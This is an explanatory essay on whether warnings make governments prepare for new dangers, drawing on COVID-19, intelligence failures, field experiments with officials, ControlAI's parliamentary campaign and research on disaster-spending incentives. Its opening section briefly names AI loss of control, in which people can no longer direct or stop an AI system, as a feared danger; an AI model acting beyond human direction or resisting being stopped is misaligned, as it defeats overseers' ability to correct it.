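# Does warning governments about a future technology make them prepare? The evidence, and what COVID-19 shows about reacting late

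## The steps between hearing a warning and being ready

Government preparedness consists of the plans, legal powers, stocks, staff, money and practice a state already has that would let it respond at once to a particular event. Scientists, intelligence analysts and campaigners try to improve it by sending people who could act a warning, meaning a message that a specific harm may come. Researchers who study war and epidemics have long asked how often this works. The same question now arises for transformative technologies, which people expect to change the economy, security or daily life as much as electricity or nuclear weapons did, and above all for artificial intelligence. Many people who warn governments about AI expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual work, and later superintelligence, which would far exceed them. One danger they name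 is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

COVID-19 gives the clearest reason to doubt that a warning is enough. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that an influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020. Both Britain and the United States had also rehearsed for a pandemic. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on their ability to handle epidemics, rated those two the best prepared in the world. *Casualties of preparedness*, a critique of the index, starts from that rating. Yet both countries reacted late in early 2020. A reaction is late, in the strict sense, if it begins only after the harm is visible, even though earlier action was possible on what was known at the time.

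### Seven steps

Part of the puzzle is that people use the word "aware" for several different conditions. According to West, in *Best In Brief*, the management scholars Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman divide the process of responding to a danger into recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation. Mobilisation includes both writing a plan and buying the equipment, which leave a government in very different positions, so it helps to divide the process into seven steps: hearing, believing, giving priority, writing a plan, paying for capacity, setting a trigger, and acting on it.

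In an invented example, a space-weather scientist tells energy ministry officials in a mid-sized country that a severe solar storm could burn out the large transformers on the national grid, and that replacements would take more than a year to arrive. The officials have heard the warning, and are aware of the risk in the strict sense, once they can say what such a storm is and what it might do, even if they think it far-fetched. They believe the warning when they accept that a storm could really come while they are in office. They give it priority when it displaces something else, such as a meeting or a rival item on the minister's list. The ministry completes these first three steps. The minister reads the briefing, finds it convincing, moves solar storms to the top of the department's list of risks and gives a speech about them to a conference of grid engineers.

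After the speech, nobody writes a contingency plan, which is a written decision made in advance about who does what if a named event happens. Here, the plan would need to specify whether the grid operator may black out a region to save its transformers, and who must approve it. Building capacity would mean buying spare transformers, passing the emergency law, hiring engineers and letting them practise. The finance ministry declines to pay for this because no storm has ever hit the country. Nobody sets a trigger either, which is a sign agreed in advance that puts the plan into action, such as a forecast of a storm above a certain strength. Then, one Friday evening, an uncertain forecast gives a day's notice of a storm. The officials all know about solar storms, but they spend the night trying to establish who can order a shutdown, and the power fails before they find out.

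Preparation has failed at different steps in different cases. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978), a study of why intelligence fails, puts much of the blame on the second step, because leaders often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. Britain got as far as planning for a pandemic, but its plan did not fit the one that came. The planners had not anticipated that people without symptoms would spread the disease, and Mengesha and colleagues argue that this made the response ineffective. In conflict prevention, *Warning Without Response* (Monnier, Benett and colleagues) finds problems at the end of the chain. It attributes much of the warning-response gap, the gap between a warning and any action that follows, to unclear triggers and divided institutions. It adds that the gap is sometimes purely logistical, because nobody has the people or equipment in place to respond quickly.

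The trigger is the step that people most easily overlook. Officials would like to wait for a clear sign, but clear signs tend to come late. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter drew this lesson from Pearl Harbor in 1962. She wrote that signs of an attack will almost always be ambiguous, so governments should arrange beforehand actions that are "right and feasible in response to ambiguous signals", including false ones (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *First Lady of Intelligence*). Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, similarly concluded from Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War that planning is inadequate if it depends on unambiguous warning. A sensible trigger therefore sets off an action that the government can accept having taken by mistake. The invented ministry might call in its engineers on a weak forecast and cut the power only on a strong one.

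The steps are also less orderly than a list makes them look. In the Harvard Gazette's *Missed opportunities* (2014), Bazerman describes busy people who see something odd, suspect that learning more would only bring bad news, and don't look further. He says the truth is often somewhere between failing to notice and noticing but failing to act. Governments can also skip a step. Mengesha and colleagues want them to pay for capacities that would help in many possible futures, and for cheap protection against the worst ones, without first settling how likely each future is. A ministry could then buy spare transformers while still doubting that the storm will come. The seven steps describe being ready, but a government with no plan can sometimes improvise well enough to reach a tolerable outcome.

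### How to tell which step a government has reached

Each step leaves different traces.

| Step | What an outsider can count or check | What that leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Mentions in speeches, strategies and debates | Whether the speaker believes it |
| Believing | Confidential surveys that ask officials for probabilities | Whether the belief would survive a budget round |
| Giving priority | Rank on a risk register, a named senior owner, ministers' time | Whether anyone has new work to do |
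| Writing a plan | The document, and outside experts' review of it | Whether it fits the event that comes |
| Paying for capacity | Budgets, laws in force, staff in post, stocks, results of exercises | Whether leaders will use it |
| Setting a trigger | A named sign, action and person in a plan or law | Whether the sign comes early enough |
| Acting | Days between the sign and the first measure | Whether it was a good measure |

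Speeches and signatures are the easiest evidence to count, and almost all of them belong in the first row. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that in September 2024 an international group of AI experts, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, signed a statement calling on governments to set up institutions for AI "emergency preparedness". The signatures are good evidence of what the signatories wanted, but not that any government hired anyone. A minister's signature is only slightly stronger evidence of preparation, because a minister can sign a declaration without moving any money from another programme.

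Britain since the pandemic offers some better measures of preparedness. The UK Government (2025), replying to the country's COVID-19 inquiry, described internal operational plans for each catastrophic risk that divide the work between the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, and the department in charge of the risk. A minister told Parliament in April 2026 that independent experts would examine preparations for the most significant risks, according to Parallel Parliament's *UK Resilience Academy* (2026). The government's 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of the state's response capabilities and, for the first time, had a "red team" look for holes in it, Mengesha and colleagues report. The last phase of Pegasus, a current pandemic exercise, was to cover recovery and was due in the summer of 2026, with a report promised by ministers for the winter,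 according to a Lords debate on Parallel Parliament (2026). These measures come much closer to preparedness than a count of speeches does, but they are harder to check from outside because the operational plans are internal and the full risk assessment is classified.

Even a careful measure of capacity can mislead, and the Global Health Security Index is the best-studied example. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health*, found no correlation between two sets of preparedness scores and how fast countries detected and responded to COVID-19 or how many people died. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger European Union countries and Britain over time and found that the relationship between scores and death rates depended on when it was measured. Early in the pandemic, better-scoring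 countries had higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation had vanished by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that better-scoring countries tended to have lower death rates.

Some of the early result was probably an artefact. Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, note that countries with strong health systems count their dead more completely, which makes them look worse. They point to a later analysis that used excess deaths (deaths above the normal number), adjusted for the age of the population and covered two full years, and found that higher scores went with fewer deaths. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index, was one of the bodies behind that analysis, as CIDRAP's *Study finds strong link between pandemic preparedness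 and fewer COVID deaths* reports, so readers may want to discount it somewhat. Its most useful finding is that the part of the score covering government effectiveness and public trust had the strongest link to deaths, while more traditional measures of preparedness mattered less. Stoto and colleagues conclude that capacity is necessary but does little unless leaders use it. A good score on the fifth step of the chain is therefore weak evidence of success on the seventh.

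### Three problems with the evidence

Almost everything known about warnings comes from looking back, and people who know how a story ended tend to think the ending was always likely. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) found that participants gave higher estimates for the same outcomes when they knew what had happened. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, however, participants rated events as less foreseeable after learning the result. Their memory of their own predictions still shifted towards what had happened, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on witnesses at a public inquiry and makes documents dated before the event safer evidence.

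Documents cited as ignored warnings need careful reading. The Rwandan genocide of 1994 is the standard example of a catastrophe that outsiders could have prevented had they listened. *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) re-examines the sources that other writers cite as ignored warnings and finds that most contained no actual warning. They described tensions or incidents, and the picture was more ambiguous than later accounts suggest. *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy*, a chapter by the same three writers in the same book, says that a warning may contain claims about what is going to happen, why it matters to the recipient and what to do. Any document later cited as proof that "they knew" can be checked for these claims, and a report that mentions a danger deep in the text without asking anyone to act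 is weak proof.

The second problem is selection bias, because historians and inquiries study disasters and so see the warnings that came true. Grabo's *Warning Intelligence*, a text on the analyst's craft, opens with the "classic warning problems" that every student knows, which are military disasters such as Pearl Harbor. Few books are written about warnings that came to nothing. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950, heard predictions of war year after year, denied them each time, and was "only wrong twice". The story is a joke about complacency, but it also illustrates a real difficulty for officials. Most alarms in most years are false, so an official who dismisses all of them will usually be right but will miss the few that are real.

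Nobody has measured well how often warnings of new dangers prove correct. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases in health and the environment that critics had called needless regulation. About a third turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. Only four proved to be false alarms, among them the American action against swine flu in 1976. Hansen and Tickner infer that fear of false alarms is misplaced. That may be fair for regulation, but the count is much weaker evidence about warnings in general, because it included a case only if a government had acted on the warning. It therefore excluded the supposed link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism, which was a false alarm by any ordinary standard.

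The last problem is that nobody sees what would have happened without the warning. Suppose ten governments receive a warning and six of them prepare. If five of those six would have prepared anyway because a neighbouring country had just suffered the same disaster, the warning accounts for only one of the six. A warning can also look mistaken because it worked. Betts quotes the historian Avi Shlaim, who points out that if an analyst predicts an attack and the enemy calls it off because surprise is gone, the prediction looks wrong and the analyst foolish. Comparing warned and unwarned governments only partly solves the problem, because people tend to warn those most at risk or most likely to listen. Experiments that randomly choose which officials receive a message avoid this difficulty, but they usually measure beliefs and intentions soon afterwards, so they test the early steps far better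 than the late ones.

### Where opinions divide

The evidence is loose enough that people who have studied the same events disagree about how much a warning is worth. Some think officials generally act once someone warns them clearly, so good information is what is scarce. Others think officials often know already, but that incentives and the way governments are organised hold them back. A third group fears that raising the alarm can do harm, for instance by persuading governments to race for a dangerous technology. Still others think a late reaction may be good enough for AI because they expect a slow takeoff, in which AI takes years to become very powerful and weaker systems show problems first. They think this period might also include a warning shot, a harmful but survivable event that shows the larger danger is real.

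## The view that officials act once they are told

Lawmakers deal with hospitals, taxes, farming and war in the same week. A British parliamentarian often has a team of two to five people and no time to find and interpret technical papers, according to García Martínez in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She works for ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. In its impact report, ControlAI (2026) attributes the lack of action to an "awareness gap". Preventing superintelligence would take money, diplomacy and years of attention, and the group argues that officials will not commit these to a danger they barely know about.

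Officials can be ignorant of quite basic facts. García Martínez quotes an American campaigner, writing as Mass_Driver, who visited congressional offices in late 2024 and early 2025. Staff in at least five offices were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers, and the director of a district office asked for material explaining what a data centre is. People who do not know these things can hardly have weighed the dangers of AI and decided to do nothing.

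If ignorance is the main obstacle, officials should want good information, change their minds when they get it, and then change what their governments do. Governments that already have the information should mostly have acted on it. Economists and political scientists have tested all of these predictions in the field, mostly with everyday policies rather than disasters.

### What Brazilian mayors did with good evidence

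The best support for this view comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments covering 2,150 municipalities, run at conferences held by the national confederation to which most municipalities belong. In one, 764 officials, about half of them mayors, estimated how much an early-childhood programme would raise children's test scores in their own town. Each official then received 100 tickets for a lottery to win a trip to the United States, and could give up some of them to learn what a study of such a programme had found. They offered 45 tickets on average, which the researchers valued at about US$36, and only 1% offered none.

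The researchers set the price at zero for most participants, so nearly everyone saw a result, including people who would not have paid much for it. They then asked for a fresh estimate. On average it followed a simple rule:

new estimate ≈ 0.68 × old estimate + 0.32 × the study's result

Suppose an official expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations, roughly what two extra years of high school achieve in Brazil, and then saw a study that found 0.1. On average, the official's new estimate would be about 0.3. Officials gave larger studies more weight, though less than the difference in size justified, and there was little sign that they favoured results they already agreed with. Individual responses varied widely, with about 28% of officials keeping their original estimate and 15% moving it away from the study's result. Rounding may explain part of this, because the tablet accepted answers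 only in steps of 0.1.

The other experiment tested whether information changed policy. In late 2016, researchers randomly invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors attending a convention to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their local taxes. The presenter explained what trials of such letters had found, showed a model letter and gave out a short summary. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and reached 81% of them. In the uninvited group, 32% of municipalities were sending reminders. Attending the session raised that figure by about 10 percentage points.

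That estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from about zero to 21 points. It also applies only to mayors who attended because they were invited. Averaged over all the invited mayors, most of whom did not attend, the gain is about four points. Even so, one short talk seems to have changed what some governments were doing more than a year later. Tax officials in those towns also held more accurate beliefs about the letters, which suggests that mayors passed the information on. Mayors who could not stand for re-election responded about as much as the others.

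Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they are cheap and easy, which limits what the result can show about warnings. A mayor can send letters without a new law, more staff or much political risk, and any extra revenue goes into the municipality's own budget. Several trials had already shown that the letters work, and the invitation came through an organisation the mayors trusted. A warning about a new danger seldom has any of these advantages. The energy ministry in the solar-storm example would have to buy expensive transformers without a trial showing that they work, and if no storm came, the purchase would have no visible benefit. The researchers accept that costlier or more contentious policies might not spread so readily. They also cannot rule out that a plain recommendation, with no evidence behind it, would have worked just as well, which would mean the mayors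 had lacked a ready-made policy more than knowledge of how well it worked.

### Cities that knew what worked and did not use it

American cities offer a harder test, because they had produced the evidence themselves. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments test small changes to their letters and emails. City staff helped design each message and dealt with legal and political objections before the trial began, and the team presented the results to the city afterwards. Years later, staff who remembered a result described it correctly in 14 of 15 cases.

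Yet the cities later used a tested message after only 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%. The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 30% of the messages that had clearly worked and 25% of those that had shown no benefit or had done worse than the original, a gap that chance could easily produce. Adoption depended much more on whether the city had been sending some version of the message before the trial. Cities adopted the new wording in 14 of the 21 cases where they had, but kept the message in only 6 of the 52 cases where the trial had created it from scratch. That is a gap of 55 percentage points, compared with the 11 expected by a group of 118 forecasters, mainly researchers but also some government workers and people who run such trials.

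DellaVigna and colleagues explain this by organisational inertia. If a city already sends a letter every year, someone has the job of sending it and can change the wording with little effort, but if a letter was created for a trial, nobody has the job of sending it once the trial ends. Other findings fit this account. Cities that dropped a new message usually sent nothing in its place, so they had not simply preferred other wording. The gap in adoption between new and existing messages was about as wide online as on paper, so printing and postage costs are unlikely to explain it, and it remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city. Where a letter already existed, cities did seem to respond to evidence. They adopted 90% of the versions that had clearly worked and 45% of the rest, although these percentages are uncertain because there were only 21 such trials.

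The researchers also asked city officials what would most help them adopt a successful message. Officials said it would help most if decision-makers made it a priority, and they rated stronger evidence and reminders as least useful. One respondent said that if an employee's manager does not expect evaluation, "it falls off their priority list". The cities got about a third of the improvement they could have had by adopting everything that worked.

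These results are strong evidence against the idea that officials usually fail to act because they lack information. They conflict less with the Brazilian experiment than they seem to. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the session had a much larger effect in towns that were already sending reminder letters, although they say that another model fits the data too. A warning may therefore be more likely to prompt action when a department can change an existing plan or exercise than when it would need to set up a new office. This is a guess, because a letter about parking fines is very different from a plan for a catastrophe. The trials also involved little cost or political resistance, and most disaster preparations would face more of both.

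### Getting lawmakers to look at AI

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment on whether lawmakers will look at information about AI, a step that comes before acting on it. In late 2021, about a year before the release of ChatGPT, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. They randomly assigned each office to receive a story (for example, about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition), expert information with a fact sheet, or, as a control, only background on the think tank. The emails also stressed either technological competition or ethics, which made six versions. Schiff and Schiff then recorded whether anyone clicked on the links, registered for a webinar for legislators that December, or attended it.

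Emails with expert information drew 28% more engagement than the control email, and emails with stories drew 34% more, so stories did at least as well as facts. These increases are relative, so if 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the control email, about 13 would have responded to either of the others. The ethical emails drew as much interest as the economic ones. Schiff and Schiff add, in their summary for a London School of Economics blog, that legislators in states without AI legislation were more likely to engage, which is what we would expect if people who know less want to learn more. But legislatures with more staff and resources also engaged more, so such emails may miss many of the people who most need them.

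A click shows that someone paid attention for a moment, but not that the legislator believed the message or that the state acted on it. In *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) tested narrative messages about early childcare on state legislators and found that stories that attract attention can also lose support. The politics of AI may also have changed since 2021. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff describe early American policymaking on AI as apparently bipartisan and study how such issues turn partisan.

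Meetings in person allow more time to persuade. In the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes briefing about 75 legislators in a Southern state. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and drew four at random for each legislator to see how information changed their positions. The Niskanen Center draws the optimistic lesson that lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues and follow when those colleagues change their minds. A campaign that persuades a few respected members might then reach many more.

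### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI says this happened in Britain. Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez held 140 introductory briefings, 126 with parliamentarians, in person or online, and 14 with only their staff. MPs made up 42% of the sample, peers 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures most of the rest. She asked them to support a statement that cites experts' warnings of human extinction from AI, describes superintelligence as a danger to national and global security, and calls for the binding regulation that Britain has promised. More than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026, although staffers and MPs had told her that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction".

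The first ten supporters were the hardest to win. The number then grew steadily with each round of briefings. At 40 or 50, supporters began introducing colleagues, and meetings became easier to get. García Martínez also credits other causes, including the spread of sexualised deepfakes, the visible pace of AI development, and emails from constituents. Her account agrees with what Zelizer found about cues, but all the figures come from the campaign, and nobody randomly chose which parliamentarians to brief. Those who accept a meeting about superintelligence are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email.

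lgonza and a co-writer later compared the campaign with eight others. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also commented on their draft. They disclose these ties, but the comparison is not independent. They report that 125 parliamentarians had signed by 5 May 2026, and that about 48.5% of those who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. Other supporters signed without one. They rank ControlAI at or near the top for speed. Their figures for four of the campaigns, with the monthly rates worked out, are as follows.

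| Campaign | Who signed | Time taken | Signatures per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, on superintelligence | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 7.8 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 3.7 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 |

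ControlAI's lead over the People's Pledge is fragile. The comparison counts from December 2024, but García Martínez says she began briefing in September. Counted from then, the rate falls to about six a month. Only 93 of the 125 supporters sat at Westminster, and about half of those 93 were in the Lords, while the People's Pledge counted only MPs. On the other hand, ControlAI had only about three people on this work and an issue that hardly anyone in Parliament had discussed, whereas the People's Pledge started with 61% of the public already wanting a referendum. The comparison is still good evidence that a small team can quickly persuade politicians to sign something alarming and unfamiliar.

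It is harder to say how much a signature matters. Signing the parliamentary motion for the Big Ask committed an MP to very little, yet the government had a climate bill on its agenda 18 months after the campaign began, and the bill became law in 2008. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs as part of that campaign, and most politicians already accepted its cause. By May 2026, ControlAI's supporters had secured two debates in the Lords and proposed an amendment to a bill. Most of the people ControlAI briefs are backbenchers, who can question ministers but cannot write a department's contingency plan or hire its staff. Lgonza and the co-writer counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

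García Martínez reports that a parliamentarian stopped her halfway through one briefing to ask what action to take, and said, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." She now brings up practical next steps earlier in the conversation. The World Economic Forum (2021) published similar advice after the first year of COVID-19, telling people who warn decision-makers to present a solution along with the problem, preferably a small, concrete one. The Brazilian mayors had such a solution in the model letter. Campaigners against superintelligence have a harder task, because a single lawmaker can do little about the international agreement they want.

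### When a warning persuades

Other researchers doubt that "telling" is the right way to think about warnings. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *Warning about War*, treat a warning as an attempt to persuade, which may fail because of the person giving it, the message, or the relationship between that person and the official. They studied how the United States, Britain, Germany and three international organisations received warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. They look separately at whether a warning won attention, changed attitudes or led to action. A warning that no one acted on is not necessarily a complete failure, since it may still have changed an official's mind.

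In King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded*, Meyer disagrees with the common complaint that leaders do not listen or lack political will. Sometimes the warning itself was poor. PeaceLab's *Warning about conflicts and pandemics* (2020) extended the argument to COVID-19 and urged people not to blame only the decision-makers, because expert warners also needed to do better. This gives some support to the idea that clearer communication would help, but warners would need to do much more than present accurate facts.

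Whether officials heed a warning depends heavily on who sends it. *Warning about War*, by Meyer and colleagues, distinguishes "inside-up" warnings, which analysts and diplomats send to their superiors, from "outside-in" warnings, which come from journalists and non-governmental organisations. Its conclusions list the six most important factors. Two concern the source: the ability and credibility of the insiders, and the involvement of a small group of highly capable and credible outsiders. A third is how difficult the particular conflict is to diagnose, which limits how definite an honest warning can be. The other three mostly concern the recipient: how much the country has at stake politically, how many other issues compete for attention, and which policies officials already favour. Warners can build credibility and write more clearly, but they have little influence over what else a minister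 has to deal with at the time.

García Martínez learned from a colleague that relationships take time. When an MP offered to fetch drinks before a short meeting that was already running late, she declined because the queue was long, but her colleague accepted. The colleague explained afterwards that people who rush through their talking points and leave look as if they are selling something.

Like most research on warnings, the study covers only conflicts that turned violent. Its factors still help explain why it is hard to warn governments about superintelligence. Experts disagree about the danger, the campaigners are outsiders, and ministers hear far more often from companies that want to build more powerful AI.

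## The view that incentives and organisation are the obstacle

After Hurricane Betsy hit New Orleans in 1965, the American federal government began improving the city's levees and other flood defences. The planned completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, and Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, before the work was due to finish. The government knew that hurricanes hit New Orleans, and it had a plan and some of the money. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) cites this case in arguing that governments neglect preparation because voters give them little reason to prepare. People who hold this view can accept that many officials are ignorant, but they doubt that informing them will achieve much while preparation wins no votes and nobody in the organisation is responsible for it.

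### What American voters reward

Healy and Malhotra collected county records of votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, federal disaster spending, and disaster damage to property and crops. The records covered America's 3,141 counties, leaving out Alaska, which does not report its votes by county. Relief spending included payments to farmers who had lost their harvest, and preparedness spending included flood control and earthquake planning. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

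The researchers then tested whether the president's party did better in a county after federal disaster spending there rose. They compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings and the party's previous result. Relief spending clearly helped the party. An increase from $1 to $10 per person went with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, and they estimated that each extra vote cost about $27,000. Preparedness spending brought no gain. Even at the favourable end of the margin of error, the gain would be less than a sixth of that from the same percentage increase in relief. Voters also did not seem to reward the party later, when a disaster struck a county that had prepared in the previous election cycle.

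Voters rewarded relief only when the money went directly to individuals, and gave no credit for collective relief such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so Healy and Malhotra could not tell whether voters would reward preparation if they received the money directly. The results therefore don't show that voters simply like relief and dislike preparation. Voters could also easily have missed the preparedness spending, which came to less than $2 per person in each three-year period, excluding grants to fire departments, which grew after the September 11 attacks. Larger projects earned no more votes than small ones, but none was on the scale that a new kind of catastrophe might require.

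### Where the figure of $15 comes from

This pattern would do little harm if preparation did not work. Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 of preparedness spending prevents about $15 of future damage. They began by comparing the damage in each county with preparedness spending there over the previous two election cycles, and found that 1% more spending went with 0.105% less damage. They then applied this to national totals:

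- Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, and 0.105% of that is about $49.4 million.
- Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, and 1% of that is $6.7 million.
- Dividing $49.4 million by $6.7 million gives $7.37 of damage avoided for each extra dollar, within a single cycle.

Flood defences last longer than one cycle, so the researchers added the savings from later cycles. They assumed a 4% annual interest rate and that the defences lose 6% of their value each year. Each cycle's saving is then worth about two-thirds of the previous one, and the total is about $15.

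The $15 figure is very uncertain. The standard error on the 0.105 is 0.042, which implies a plausible range of roughly $3 to $27 even if the assumptions about interest and wear are right. The spending was also not allocated at random. Counties tend to prepare after a bad disaster, when their damage would probably fall anyway because another one is unlikely to follow so soon. Healy and Malhotra adjusted for past damage and past relief, which reduced the estimated effect by about a fifth. They also warn that $15 is an average, so the next dollar would save less if the government funded the most urgent projects first. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out any deaths and injuries prevented.

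The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* gives a range of $4 to $15 saved per dollar spent on preparation, although the upper figure may come from Healy and Malhotra. The US Chamber of Commerce puts the saving at $13, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). Past preparation for floods and storms seems to have been worth more than it cost. None of these figures measures the return on preparing for a danger that has never occurred, because there is no record of past damage from which to calculate it.

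### An official's calculation

The energy minister in the solar-storm example can show how these incentives weaken a warning. All the numbers here are invented. Spare transformers would cost $60 million and would prevent $2 billion of damage if a severe storm came. Suppose the minister buys them only if

chance of a storm this term × damage avoided × share of the credit > cost

The share of the credit is the part of the avoided damage that the minister expects to benefit from politically. If it is 100%, a saving of $2 billion is worth as much to the minister as to the country. The cost counts in full because the money must come from something voters will miss. Before the warning, the minister thinks the chance of a storm is 2%. The scientist persuades the minister that it is 10%.

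| Share of the credit | Value to the minister before the warning | Value after the warning | Chance needed to justify $60 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $40 million | $200 million | 3% |
| 25% | $10 million | $50 million | 12% |
| 2% | $0.8 million | $4 million | 150% |

With full credit, the warning changes the minister's decision. With a quarter of the credit, it falls just short, and a slightly more alarming forecast would have been enough. With 2% of the credit, the minister would refuse even if the storm were certain. The scientist's warning changes only how likely the minister thinks the storm is, so in this last case better evidence and more briefings would inform the minister without making the country any less exposed.

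The minister also counts only the storms that hit during their own term. The transformers might protect the grid for decades, so most of the benefit would go to the minister's successors.

Real officials are not this selfish. Even the Brazilian mayors who could not stand for re-election responded to evidence. Concern for the public has the same effect on an official as a larger share of the credit. A warning can also change more than the minister's estimate of the probability. If the scientist publishes it, the minister may fear being blamed for ignoring it, and if it comes with a cheaper plan, preparing costs less.

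Fear of blame can also discourage action. A former American intelligence officer, writing in The Cipher Brief, argues that an official who acts on a false alarm suffers personally and visibly, while the blame for ignoring a true one is spread across predecessors and colleagues. In the invented example, this would add a further penalty for preparing whenever the storm failed to come, which is most of the time.

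### Whether voters are really the problem

Healy and Malhotra wrote that voters "seem interested only in the cure". But they studied votes, and people cannot reward prevention spending they have never heard of. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short asked Americans directly. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 adults, 69% would put prevention before relief and 20% would do the opposite. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first, and a second survey in 2023 gave similar results.

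The same researchers described an imaginary governor seeking re-election who had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending, or declined to. Extra spending on prevention gained the governor 3.3 times as much support as extra spending on relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief. *Prevention or relief* (2026), an experiment about a fictional community facing a flood, also found no greater support for relief than for prevention.

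People may be more generous in a survey than in a polling booth, so Gilens and colleagues looked at real ballots. Voters approved 82% of the disaster preparedness referendums that state legislatures put to them, compared with 75% of legislative referendums in general. The 82% is based on only 11 referendums, so the difference amounts to about one referendum, and some of the 11 followed a disaster. For example, experts called the flood risk in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but Californians did not approve $4.1 billion for flood control until 2006, after Katrina.

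The surveys and the election results can both be right. The researchers told people in the experiment what the governor had spent, but hardly anyone knows this in a real election. Gilens and colleagues suggest that thin news coverage is one reason prevention wins so few votes. The energy minister would still get almost no credit, but campaigners could help by publicising which officials prepare, as well as warning of the danger. This may have worked in the late 1990s, when FEMA, the federal emergency agency, ran Project Impact, which involved local businesses and community leaders in preparing 57 communities. Healy and Malhotra found that the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in those counties than elsewhere, relative to the previous election. They call this only suggestive, since the counties may have differed in other ways.

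Living through a disaster may not make people demand more preparation. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. Those whose households had suffered in a disaster during the past ten years gave no more to preparedness than anyone else. People in counties with more recorded damage or injuries didn't give more either, but patient people did.

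Information had a clearer effect. Bechtel and Mannino told a randomly chosen group that better preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This raised the average amount for preparedness by about $5 million, from $44 million, among both Republicans and Democrats. *Correcting Myopia* (Weller and Jamieson, 2023) found a similar effect for public health in two experiments with more than 3,400 people. The effect extended to people who had thought such programmes ineffective. A public campaign should therefore focus less on proving that the danger is real and more on showing that preparation works. That is harder for a new danger, because nobody has a figure like the one for Katrina. These experiments also measured opinions, and a modest change of opinion may never affect a vote.

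Politicians may also misread voters. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed both the American public and state legislators. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators said they were less responsive to attentive voters on preparedness than on relief. In Canada, Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023), in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, asked more than 1,500 local politicians whether they would patch up a failing bridge for another ten years or put residents through five years of disruption for a new one that would last at least 60. Politicians who thought that voters focus on the long term were more likely to choose the new bridge. The nearness of the next election made no detectable difference to their choice.

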